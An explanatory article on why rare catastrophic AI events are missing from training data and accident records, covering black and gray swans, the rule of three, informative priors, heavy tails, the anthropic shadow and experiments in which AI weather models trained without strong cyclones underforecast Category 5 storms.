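# Rare catastrophic AI events: why data miss them and how risk management can account for them

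## What counts as a rare catastrophic AI event

A rare catastrophic AI event, or "rare catastrophe", is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes, or helps someone cause, enormous harm, and which is very unlikely on any one occasion. Examples include a chatbot helping someone build a dangerous pathogen and a failure in software that runs a national power grid. The subject draws on machine learning, where researchers study how systems behave on cases unlike the examples they learned from, and on risk analysis, which estimates how often things go badly wrong in places like nuclear plants and oil platforms. Both fields normally work from past cases, but rare catastrophes have few or none.

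### Probability, harm and exposure

Risk analysts often multiply the probability of an event by the size of the harm and call the product the expected harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of AI failure happens every month and kills one person each time, while another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people:

$$12 \times 1 = 12 \text{ deaths a year} \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 100 \text{ deaths a year}$$

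The unlikely failure has an expected death toll about eight times that of the monthly failure. But ten years of records would show about 120 deaths from the monthly failure and, with about 99.9 percent probability, none from the unlikely one. Anyone who set priorities by counting past deaths would therefore wrongly rank the monthly failure first.

An event that is rare on any one occasion can still be likely over enough exposure, which is the amount of use over which it could have happened, such as miles driven or queries answered. If a failure has a 1 in 100 million chance per conversation, an individual user has little reason to think about it, but a company whose system holds a million conversations a day should expect one failure about every hundred days. A claim that an event is rare therefore means little without a unit, such as per conversation or per day.

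The usual starting point for an estimate is a base rate, the number of past events divided by exposure. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), a guide to risk for the offshore industry, gives the example of an analyst who wants the probability of a large leak on one installation next year. Statistics from other installations suggest 2 leaks per 100 installation-years. This installation has had many small leaks but never a large one, and the analyst may end up at 5 in 100. Comparing different installations or incidents would have produced a different number. In the guide's view, the final figure is the analyst's degree of belief, given what the analyst knows, and there is no "true" probability behind it.

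That industry has real leaks to count. No AI catastrophe of a new kind has occurred, and the absence of events over a short exposure is consistent with a very wide range of underlying rates.

The same guide warns against treating risk as only expected harm. Someone might assign a probability of 0.50 to both heads on a coin toss and a terrorist attack, with strong knowledge behind the first figure and perhaps almost none behind the second. Similarly, the 1 in 10,000 in the calculation above could come from decades of engineering data or from a guess, and the product would be 100 deaths either way. The multiplication is still worth doing because it shows that a low probability alone is no reason to ignore an event, but it doesn't measure how reliable that probability is.

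### Black swans and gray swans

The best-known vocabulary for surprising disasters comes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb's book *The Black Swan*. Its prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds* (Taleb, 2010), defines a black swan as an event with three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. Its impact is extreme, whether good or bad. After it happens, people construct explanations that make it look predictable. The name refers to the Old World belief that all swans were white, which was based on an enormous number of sightings until a single black swan in Australia disproved it.

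The third attribute affects how anyone should read an accident report. Investigators working backwards from a disaster will nearly always find warning signs, but that doesn't mean anyone could have told those signs apart beforehand from all the others that led nowhere.

Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. Taleb calls the search for an "objective" black swan the most severe mistake that readers make with his idea. He gives the example of the attacks of September 11, 2001, which were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. The Association of Corporate Treasurers' *Black swan* retells his other example, a turkey that people feed for 1,000 days and slaughter shortly before Christmas. The slaughter surprises the turkey because it mistakes a lack of evidence of danger for evidence of safety. The butcher has no longer record of feedings than the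 turkey does, but he expects the slaughter because he knows how the farm works.

Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, classifies events by what people know about them. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) separates events that nobody knows about, events that other people know about but the analyst does not, and events that people have thought of but judged too improbable to happen. He argues that these call for different measures, and AI cases support this. If a developer's engineers know of a flaw but the regulator does not, the remedy is disclosure, and further research would add little. If everyone has heard of a danger and dismissed it, somebody needs to re-examine why they dismissed it.

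Not everyone accepts a definition that shifts with the observer. In *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Barth and Schreft (2025) find a tension in describing an event as both rare and unpredictable. Calling an event rare places it within a known range of outcomes, so somebody must already have conceived of it. They therefore reserve "black swan" for unknown unknowns, use "grey swan" for events that people know are possible but cannot assign probabilities to, and use "white swan" for infrequent events that existing models handle well. They draw these distinctions for a practical reason, which is that better prediction only helps against dangers people can describe. They argue that the only defense against dangers nobody has conceived of is a system that can keep working through a shock from any direction.

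That argument seems right for policy. Their claim to have removed the observer is less convincing, because they allow an event to count as a black swan even if someone had imagined it, as long as the common understanding was badly wrong. This replaces an individual observer with a collective one. Writers also disagree about how to apply the labels. Barth and Schreft class the COVID-19 pandemic as a black swan, but they cite other writers who call it grey and Taleb, who calls it white.

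"Gray swan" has a more stable meaning in climate science. Lin and Emanuel (2015), in *Grey swan tropical cyclones*, use it for high-impact storms that people would not predict from history alone but may be able to foresee by combining historical data with physical knowledge. Their most striking case is the Persian Gulf, where no one has ever recorded a tropical cyclone, so the storm record alone cannot be used to estimate the risk. Lin and Emanuel instead simulated the large-scale conditions in which cyclones form, used a physical model to generate storms in those conditions, and ran the storms through a model of coastal flooding. Most of the 3,100 simulated storms affecting Dubai began inside the Gulf. From these simulations, the researchers estimated that Dubai has around a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a storm surge of about 4 meters.

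Other authors use the term similarly. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, describe gray swans as plausible but unobserved extreme events, and GARP's *Swans, Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates* quotes Taleb applying the term to extremes that analysts can model. Barth and Schreft differ because their grey swans lie within human experience, and a first cyclone in the Persian Gulf would not. The climate scientists' usage is more useful for AI. In that usage, a gray swan is an event that people know is possible but that is so rare that the available record contains no example of it.

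By that definition, most AI catastrophes that people can describe today are gray swans, because someone has already described them. A black swan would be a disaster that no one has described. The swan terms concern what people know about an event, while "rare catastrophe" concerns its probability and harm, so both can apply to the same event. An event may also be a gray swan to a researcher who studies it and a black swan to the hospital administrator whose systems it shuts down.

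### Two kinds of missing data

Data on rare catastrophic AI events can be missing in two senses. An AI system may encounter a situation that its training examples did not include, or it may cause a kind of disaster that has never happened, leaving risk analysts with no past cases to count. It is useful to distinguish the two because they need different remedies.

The gap in training comes from how developers build machine-learning systems. They adjust a system until its outputs fit a large collection of examples, the training set, and then measure its performance on examples they kept back, the test set. A distribution describes how often each kind of case occurs, and its tail holds the most extreme and least frequent values. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few of those extremes account for much of the total. A tail case may appear in the training set a handful of times, but an out-of-distribution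 case is so unlike the training data that it has no close counterpart there. Developers often draw the test set from the same source as the training set. The test set then probably lacks the same cases, so a good score is no evidence that the system can handle them.

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from weather forecasting. The researchers trained a version of FourCastNet, an AI forecasting model, on data without strong tropical cyclones. They then gave it the early stages of Hurricane Lee, a 2023 storm that reached Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale. The model forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in its output indicated that the forecast was unreliable. On ordinary weather it did about as well as versions trained on the full data, so checking only its everyday accuracy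 would not have revealed the problem.

Sun and colleagues created that gap on purpose, but ordinary training sets have similar gaps. In Smart Cities Dive's *Can AI accurately predict weather* (2026), Pedram Hassanzadeh, one of the study's leaders, points out that AI weather models typically learn from only about the last 40 years. A storm that strikes a given coast once in 1,000 years has roughly a 4 percent chance of appearing in a 40-year record.

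If power companies handed minute-by-minute control of their grids to AI systems, an insurer might want to know how often such a system would black out half a continent for a month. The accident record would provide no base rate, because it contains no such event. The period of exposure would also be short, and the system running the grid next year might differ a good deal from this year's. The insurer could use the record of blackouts under human operators, but only by assuming that AI systems fail in the same ways and about as often, which is what it is trying to find out.

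A situation missing from the training data can lead directly to a kind of disaster missing from the accident record. Suppose the developers trained the grid system on twenty years of ordinary demand. One summer, a record heat wave coincides with the loss of two transmission lines, a combination absent from that data. The system treats the situation as an ordinary hot afternoon, the closest match in its training, and routes power accordingly. Like the storm model, it gives no warning that anything is unusual, so no operator steps in. Lines overload and trip, their load shifts to other lines, and the blackout spreads.

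Unfamiliar inputs and catastrophes can also occur without each other. AI systems encounter unfamiliar inputs all the time and mostly make small, harmless mistakes. Conversely, a system might help an attacker with chemistry that its training data covered thoroughly. It would be working as its developers trained it to, well inside its training distribution, and the result could still be an unprecedented catastrophe. Better training data would not prevent this and might make it worse.

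Developers can sometimes fill a gap in training data with simulated events. Hakim and Agrawal start from real hurricanes and search for small changes to the initial conditions that make a weather model produce an extreme outcome. They turned Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, into a storm with a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012, and a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's (lower pressure means a stronger storm). They list synthetic training data among the uses for such storms. Simulation can't fill gaps in the accident record in the same way, because a simulated disaster can inform an estimate but doesn't add to the count of real ones. Waiting for more real disasters would defeat the purpose of estimating the risk.

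### Evidence in place of a track record

When analysts have no record of an event, they have to estimate its likelihood by other means, and their choice of method can change the answer a great deal. For Cairns, Australia, an earlier study statistically extended the historical storm record and estimated the once-in-1,000-years storm surge at about 2.3 meters. Lin and Emanuel's physical simulations put it at about 3.5 meters, which they report is more consistent with geological traces of ancient floods. But simulations depend on theoretical assumptions. When Lin and Emanuel changed their assumption about how storm sizes vary, the estimated interval between surges like the one that hit Tampa, Florida, in 1921 fell from between 100 and 300 years to as little as 60.

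Theory can help with AI too, but nobody has equations that describe an AI system and its users as well as physics describes the atmosphere, so researchers have to rely more on other evidence. They can run controlled experiments, as Sun and colleagues did when they removed the strong storms from a training set to see what the model would do without them. They can observe deployed systems and compare failures with exposure, which works best when exposure is large and has been measured, as with miles driven. They can also test a system many times and use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to extrapolate from its worst results to even rarer ones.

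Another source is near misses, which are unplanned events that did no harm but would have done so under slightly different conditions. They are a type of precursor, an event or condition with some but not all of the ingredients of an accident. Engineers in older industries have long studied precursors. Where even precursors are scarce, analysts ask experts to forecast a catastrophe directly or to estimate the probability of each step in a model of how it could happen. Separately, studies of how people respond to warnings address whether anyone will act on an estimate of a disaster they have never seen.

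## Why sampling and training miss rare events

Tests and training sets are limited samples of the situations an AI system will encounter in use. If an event is rare relative to the sample size, the sample probably won't contain it, so its absence is only weak evidence that it won't happen in use.

### How much a clean test record rules out

Suppose that a failure has probability $p$ on each trial and that the trials are independent, so the result of one has no effect on the next. Each trial passes without a failure with probability $1-p$. The probability that $n$ trials all pass is that number multiplied by itself $n$ times:

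$$\Pr(\text{no failures in } n \text{ trials}) = (1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

The approximation works when $p$ is small. The result depends on $np$, the failure rate times the number of trials, which is the expected number of failures.

If a failure happens once in a million conversations and a developer runs 100,000 test conversations before release, the expected number of failures in testing is 0.1, and the chance of seeing none is about 90 percent. If the public then holds 100 million conversations with the system, the failure will happen about 100 times. This can happen even if the developer did nothing wrong, because deployment is a sample a thousand times larger than the test. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once, the developer would need about 3 million test conversations and a reliable way to check them all.

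In practice the developer doesn't know $p$ and has only the clean record. The same formula then gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with that record. By convention, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

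The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. This gives the "rule of three": after $n$ trials with no events, the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the event's probability is about $3/n$. The exact bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for small first trials of new treatments. With 10 trials the exact bound is 26 percent and the rule gives 30 percent, but with a few hundred trials the two are almost the same. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when colleagues claimed that a series of keyhole operations had produced no deaths or complications.

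For the developer with 100,000 clean tests, the bound is 30 failures per million conversations, which would be 3,000 failures over 100 million conversations. So the test result is compatible with anything from zero to about 3,000 failures after release.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that somebody would notice a failure. If the 100,000 test conversations are 1,000 rewordings of each of 100 basic requests, and the failure depends on the request and not on the wording, then $n$ is closer to 100 and the bound is closer to 3 percent. If graders recognize only half of an AI system's failures, the chance of recording a failure on each trial is $p/2$, and the bound on $p$ doubles. Missed failures are also a concern in medicine, where *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers, advises readers of a "no serious adverse effects"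 claim to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many patients and for how long.

### Why prior assumptions matter so much

The rule of three uses only the number of trials. Analysts usually know more than that, and when the data contain no events, their prior assumptions can affect the estimate more than the data do.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) illustrates this with a medical example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The contrast agent that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has the reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent on the new agent's risk, twelve times the known risk of the old one. The clean record is weak evidence that the new agent is safer, because if it were as dangerous as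 the old one, there would be a 78 percent chance that none of the 167 patients had a reaction.

Winkler and colleagues instead start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about the risk before seeing the data. They use a family of priors with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which work as if the analyst had already seen $a$ reactions among $a+b$ imaginary patients. After $n$ real patients with no reaction, the estimated probability that the next patient has one is

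$$\frac{a}{a+b+n}$$

An analyst might expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and be 95 percent sure that it is less than five times as risky. This expectation is equivalent to data showing 0.042 reactions among 28 imaginary patients. Adding the 167 real patients lowers the estimated risk to 0.022 percent and the upper 95 percent bound to 0.11 percent, about one sixteenth of the bound from the rule of three.

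Choosing a neutral prior doesn't avoid the problem. Several priors are meant to carry no information, but in this example they give upper bounds ranging from almost zero to 1.8 percent. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should state what they know and build it into the prior.

That advice is harder to follow for a new kind of AI failure, because there is no equivalent of the old contrast agent. Suppose an analyst thinks failure rates of one in a million and one in a billion are equally likely. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50 percent to about 47.5 percent, so the tests barely help the analyst tell which rate is right. Yet over 100 million conversations, the higher rate would produce about 100 failures and the lower one probably none.

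Assuming the worst rate that the data allow can lead people to underestimate a danger. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three allows a false-positive rate of up to 3 in 13,000. If her doctors had used that figure, they would have put her chance of having the disorder at about 2 percent. A prior based on information about the test and advice from medical experts gave about 5 percent. The worst-case assumption made the disorder look less likely because a high false-positive rate makes any positive result easier to dismiss. A company could make the same mistake with an automatic monitor that has never raised a false alarm. If it assumes the highest false-alarm rate consistent with that history, it may too readily ignore the first alarm.

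### What training on average loss does with rare cases

The same shortage of examples affects training. Developers adjust a model's parameters to reduce its average loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the right answers across the training set. One might think that averaging teaches a model to ignore rare events, but in principle it doesn't. Suppose an event has probability $p$ and a model gives it probability $q$. With the logarithmic loss, which developers commonly use for language models, the expected loss is

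$$L(q) = -p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve is $-p/q + (1-p)/(1-q)$, which equals zero only when $q = p$. An ideal predictor with unlimited data would therefore give a one-in-a-million event a probability of exactly one in a million.

A training set of 100,000 independent examples cannot contain a one-in-a-million event at its true frequency. There is about a 90 percent chance that the event never appears, in which case the model fits the data best by giving it a probability of zero. There is about a 9 percent chance that the event appears once, and then the best fit is 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too high.

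Models use the same parameters for many different inputs, so what they learn from common cases can carry over to rare ones, and sometimes this works well. But many different models can fit the common cases equally well and still give different outputs for a case that isn't in the training set, and the training loss doesn't favor the model that gets that case right.

Mistakes about rare events also barely change the average. If a model gives the one-in-a-million event a probability of one in a billion, it is wrong by a factor of a thousand, but its expected loss rises by only about 0.000006. Improving the loss on ordinary cases by 0.00001 would more than make up for that. The arithmetic is similar when the situation itself is rare. If rare situations make up a fraction $\rho$ of the data, then

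$$L = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{ordinary}} + \rho\,L_{\text{rare}}$$

If $\rho$ is one in a million, even a loss 1,000 times higher on rare situations would add only about 0.1 percent to the total. This is why the weather model trained without strong hurricanes could score normally on everyday weather.

The average loss doesn't account for harm either, unless developers build that in. They can do so by multiplying the loss on dangerous cases by a large weight, but this only helps if the training set contains such cases.

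A model may have trouble learning from critical examples even when its training data include a few. Liu and Feng (2022) describe this problem mathematically in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. At each training step, software calculates a gradient for each example in a batch. The gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters would improve performance on that example. The software then uses the average gradient to adjust the parameters. Liu and Feng consider a case in which all the useful information in this average comes from rare events such as crashes and near misses, and ordinary driving scenes add only random noise.

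They compare the usual average with one that sets the contribution of every ordinary scene to zero. Both give the right direction on average, but the usual average is much noisier. If critical events make up a fraction $\rho$ of the data, the usual average has at least $1/\rho$ times the variance of the other. With one critical scene in a million, it has at least a million times the variance, or a thousand times the typical error. With so much noise, an individual training step may well move the parameters the wrong way.

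The size of that penalty depends on the assumption that gradients from ordinary scenes are typically about as large as those from critical ones. Liu and Feng argue that this is plausible early in training, when the parameters are still close to random. It seems less plausible later, because a model that handles ordinary scenes well should produce small gradients on them. The true penalty is then probably smaller, though still a real obstacle. They suggest, among other solutions, training only on critical events, but someone first has to decide what counts as critical and find those events. Crashes alone would not be enough, because the model also needs examples in which it avoided a crash.

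Whether training misses a rare event depends on how large the training set is. Something that turns up once per million words will appear about a million times in a trillion words, which is plenty to learn from. A bigger training set therefore solves the problem for many events that are rare in everyday life. For a catastrophe that has never happened, it can supply only indirect material, such as fiction, research papers and accounts of similar accidents.

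### Why heavy tails make the average misleading

So far we have treated all failures as equal, but accidents also differ in how much harm they do. Analysts normally estimate the average harm per accident by dividing the total recorded harm by the number of accidents. This works well when no single accident can account for much of the total, but badly when the distribution of harm is heavy-tailed.

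A standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability of exceeding a value $x$ falls as a power of $x$. With a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 1.2,

$$\Pr(X > x) = x^{-1.2}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1.2}{1.2-1} = 6$$

Let $X$ be the harm from one accident, in any unit, and suppose the record contains 1,000 accidents. On average, one accident in 1,000 exceeds $1000^{1/1.2} \approx 316$, so 316 is a reasonable guide to the largest accident in the record. *What You See and What You Don't See* (2020) splits the mean of such a distribution into a visible part below the largest observation and a hidden part above it. Here the hidden part is

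$$\int_{316}^{\infty} x \cdot 1.2\,x^{-2.2}\,dx = 6 \times 316^{-0.2} \approx 1.9$$

About 32 percent of the average harm comes from accidents larger than any in a typical record of 1,000.

Collecting more data reduces the hidden share of the mean only slowly. The share is still 10 percent after a million accidents, and reducing it to 1 percent would take a trillion accidents. For an exponential distribution, where extreme values become rare much faster, the same calculation gives a hidden share of less than 1 percent after only 1,000 observations.

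The observed average is unbiased because, across many hypothetical records, a few would contain an enormous accident and raise the overall average enough to compensate for the rest. But an analyst has only one record, and its average will be too low more often than not.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, tried to estimate the part of epidemic risk that past data miss. They collected 72 outbreaks since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The average death toll was 4.9 million but the median was only 76,000, because a few huge pandemics dominate the total. When they analyzed the tail in the usual way, it looked so heavy that the average would be infinite, which is impossible because a disease can't kill more people than are alive.

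To deal with this, Cirillo and Taleb used a method from *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015). It stretches the scale of death tolls so that the maximum, a world population of 7.7 billion, becomes infinite, while death tolls far below the maximum hardly change. This let them apply extreme value theory, which in this form assumes no upper limit, to the stretched death tolls above 200,000. They then converted the result back to the original scale. The estimated average rose from 13.9 million to 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above that threshold, and from 4.9 million to 7 million for all 72 epidemics.

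The 7 million figure is much less certain than the conclusion that 4.9 million is probably too low. Only about 25 epidemics were above the threshold. The parameter that describes how heavy the tail is was estimated at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, so the data are consistent with a wide range of tails. Many of the historical death tolls are also little better than anecdotes. To test the effect of errors in them, Cirillo and Taleb made 10,000 copies of the data, changing each death toll at random by up to 20 percent, and the tail remained very heavy throughout. This shows that moderate errors in the death tolls don't explain the heavy tail, but the test can't make up for having so few extreme cases.

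Nobody knows whether harm from AI accidents follows a heavy-tailed distribution. Cirillo and Taleb warn against comparing pandemics with car accidents or falls from ladders, because only infections multiply. AI failures could resemble infections in that a single flaw could cause harm in many places at once, since thousands of organizations may use copies of the same model. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, the average harm from AI accidents so far is a poor estimate of the average harm from future ones.

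### How the accident record becomes unrepresentative

Real accident records are often biased as well as too small, but the calculations above account only for the small sample size.

New technologies have very short records. The public has used AI chatbots widely for about four years without a catastrophe of a new kind. If years of use are the trials, a version of the rule of three puts the upper bound at 3/4, or 0.75 catastrophes a year. Few people think the rate is close to that high, but their reasons must come from outside the record. Counting conversations instead of years gives a tiny bound per conversation, which looks far more reassuring, but multiplying it by the average number of conversations a year gives the same 0.75. If use then grew tenfold and the risk per conversation stayed the same, the bound would rise to 7.5 a year.

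The rule of three assumes the same $p$ on every trial, but operating conditions change. Developers often replace their models, connect them to new tools and sell them to new kinds of customers. A hundred million safe conversations with last year's model are evidence about this year's model only to the extent that the two behave alike. Attackers can also raise $p$ deliberately. If one input in a million makes a system do something dangerous, ordinary users will rarely come across it, but an attacker who searches for it and finds it can use it repeatedly.

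The record also depends on what people report. A company that discovers a failure in its own product may have reasons to keep quiet, including the risk of lawsuits, regulatory action and lost customers. If people report only a fraction $r$ of failures, a record of $n$ uses with no reported failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate of $3/(rn)$ instead of $3/n$. If they report one failure in ten, the bound is ten times higher. Medicine has a similar problem, even though drug companies must run trials before selling a drug. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that some adverse effects are discovered only through reports made after a drug is on the market.

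Underreporting probably affects small failures more than catastrophes, since nobody could conceal a blackout across half a continent. But when analysts have no catastrophes to study, small failures and near misses are the data they most need. The number of reports can also rise even if a type of failure has not become more common, because journalists look for it once it becomes newsworthy.

A related distortion is survivorship bias, which comes from treating the survivors of a process as typical of everyone who went through it. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence that the diet is healthy, because the researcher looked only for people who had lived to 100. Similarly, a survey of companies that use AI to manage their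 finances would leave out any company that went bankrupt because its AI system made a bad trade.

### Disasters that would leave nobody to record them

Survivorship bias might seem worst for disasters that kill everyone, because nobody would be left to find human extinction in the historical record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on the record will therefore underestimate the most destructive risks. They call the missing part of history the "anthropic shadow", after the conditions that observers need in order to exist. They write mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, but they list AI among the human-made threats to humanity's survival.

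In their simplest model, a catastrophe strikes during some past period with probability $P$, and humanity survives it with probability $Q$. People who are alive afterwards must be in one of two situations. Either the catastrophe never happened, which has probability $1-P$, or it happened and humanity survived, which has probability $PQ$. From the survivors' point of view, the probability that it happened is therefore

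$$\Pr(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{survivors exist}) = \frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $Q = 0.1$, this comes to 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. The catastrophe has a 1 in 2 chance of striking, but survivors should expect to find it in only 1 of every 11 such periods. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the actual probability is 5.5 times the estimate from history. This ratio grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero, so they say we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone.

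Thomas accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion, because surviving for a long time is evidence that catastrophes are rare. Suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one supervolcanic eruption, which humanity survived. The table compares how well two possible values of $P$ explain this record, with $Q = 0.1$ as before.

| Probability of | if $P$ = 1/2 | if $P$ = 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
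| surviving all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% |
| survival with exactly one eruption | 0.054% | 3.9% |

If we take survival for granted, only the middle row matters, and it favors the higher eruption rate by about 4 to 1. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But survival itself favors the lower rate by about 280 to 1, so the combined evidence favors the lower rate by about 72 to 1, the same ratio as for a coin that landed heads once in 11 flips. With a long enough record, the observed frequency is a fair estimate of the true rate. Thomas calls the mistake of taking survival for granted a form of base-rate neglect, which means focusing on one new piece of evidence while ignoring how likely the hypothesis was before it.

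Thomas uses a thought experiment to answer a possible defense of the anthropic shadow, which is that people on Earth were bound to find a history without extinction, so finding one tells them nothing. In it, a Martian studies Earth's history from a safe distance. She would exist whether or not humanity had died out, so she can treat its survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. A human with the same information about Earth differs from her only in knowing "I am the human" instead of "I am the Martian", and Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

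Thomas acknowledges that part of the argument is controversial. Philosophers disagree about whether people should adjust their probabilities because some possible histories contain more observers than others, and some views would change even the Martian's estimate. He thinks ordinary reasoning about chance shouldn't depend on settling that question. This seems reasonable, since otherwise nobody could estimate a coin's bias without first working out how the result of each flip might affect the future population.

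The outcome of this dispute makes little practical difference for AI. If Thomas is right, humanity's survival for roughly 200,000 years is good evidence about natural dangers, and the rule of three puts the yearly risk of natural extinction below about 1.5 in 100,000. But capable AI systems have existed for only the last few of those years, so the long record is almost no evidence about them. Even with no anthropic shadow, the short record of capable AI only puts the rate of catastrophes below 0.75 a year.

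## Experiments with weather models on storms they never saw

A gap in the training data would matter less if a model could predict the missing cases from milder ones. Weather is a good test of this. The same physical laws govern weak and strong storms, so a model that learned those laws from weak storms might forecast strong ones correctly. Researchers also have decades of detailed weather data, so they can remove strong storms from a training set and compare the model's forecasts with real storms.

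### Removing the strong storms

Sun and colleagues did this in the experiment that included Hurricane Lee. Their model, FourCastNet, takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input extends the forecast to several days. The researchers built five training sets from the 1979 to 2015 data in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They judged a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its center and counted any cyclone in the tropics below 988 hectopascals (hPa) as strong, which is roughly Category 3 or above.

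| Training set | What the researchers took out |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every snapshot with a strong cyclone anywhere in the tropics |
| Random removal | An equal number of snapshots, none with a strong cyclone |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | Snapshots with a strong cyclone in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic cyclones | Snapshots with a strong cyclone in the tropical North Atlantic |

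The random-removal set is the control. Each snapshot covers the whole globe, so removing every one with a strong cyclone took out a quarter of the data, much of it from the cyclone season. A model trained on the rest might do badly just because it had less training data. The random-removal set lost the same amount of data with the same seasonal pattern but kept all the strong cyclones. If a model trained on that set still forecast strong storms well, the smaller amount of data could not explain poor forecasts by the other model.

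Two models trained on the same data can also differ by chance, because training starts from random parameter values. Sun and colleagues therefore trained five models on each set, 25 in all. Training each model took about a week on four graphics processors, so the whole experiment took roughly 700 processor-days, which helps explain why such tests are uncommon.

They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. For each storm, they ran every model from 51 slightly different starting states, because nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly. This produced 255 forecasts per storm for each training set, or 5,100 over all 20 storms.

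### What the models forecast

Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a single day. Almost all forecasts from the full and random-removal models reached Category 5 pressure, below 970 hPa, though about a day late. In all forecasts from the models trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and then slowly regained strength, but its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for the full five days.

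The other storms followed the same pattern. When Sun and colleagues started the forecasts a day before a cyclone crossed the 988 hPa threshold, the models trained without strong cyclones had some success at first, but the forecast storm almost stopped strengthening as the real one approached 988 hPa. When the forecasts started a day after the crossing, with a strong cyclone already in the input, the models forecast that it would weaken. In both cases the forecasts drifted back toward the range of pressures in the training set. The full and random-removal models did about equally well on these storms, so the smaller training set was not the cause. These models also underestimated the storms' strength, but by much less.

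These forecasts are dangerous because they look reassuring. Forecasters often run a model many times from slightly different starting states and are more confident when the runs agree. Across five separately trained models and 51 starting states, every run predicted that Hurricane Lee would weaken. This agreement meant little because all five models had the same gap in their training data, so running more copies or varying the starting state would not have helped. Sun and colleagues suggest looking for other signals that a model is failing, but they don't offer one.

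The models trained without strong cyclones matched the others on everyday weather and on Category 1 and 2 storms. They also forecast the paths of Category 5 cyclones about as well. A cyclone's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare.

### Storms from another ocean

The models did much better when the researchers removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data. They forecast strengthening in every test on Category 5 storms in that basin, and the pressure in many of the forecast storms fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the models trained without strong Pacific cyclones did about as well as the models trained on all the data. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because the input implicitly includes each storm's location, so what a model learned about strong storms could have applied only to the ocean where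 it saw them.

The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with central pressures below 988 hPa, but these didn't help the models predict strong tropical cyclones. Heat from condensing water vapor powers tropical cyclones, while storms at higher latitudes draw on temperature differences between air masses, and their winds relate to pressure in a different way. Atlantic hurricanes and Pacific typhoons work in much the same way, which helps explain why the models could transfer what they learned from one to the other. Transfer seems to require a training event that works in the same way and is about as strong, wherever it happened.

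One might still hope that a model which forecasts strong storms well has learned the physics behind them. Sun and colleagues checked one basic relationship, the gradient-wind balance, which holds approximately in a real cyclone above the lowest layer of air:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

The left side is the inward force that comes from the slope of a surface of equal pressure, where $g$ is gravity, $Z$ the height of the surface and $r$ the distance from the storm's center. The right side gives the two outward forces on air circling at speed $V$: the centrifugal force and the Coriolis force, which comes from the Earth's rotation and whose strength depends on $f$. The two sides matched in the ERA5 data but not in the forecasts, where they differed within about 200 kilometers of the center. The full models did no better on this test than those trained without strong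 cyclones, so they could forecast how a Category 5 storm would develop while getting this part of its physics wrong. Accurate forecasts of familiar storms are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the physics needed to forecast an unfamiliar one.

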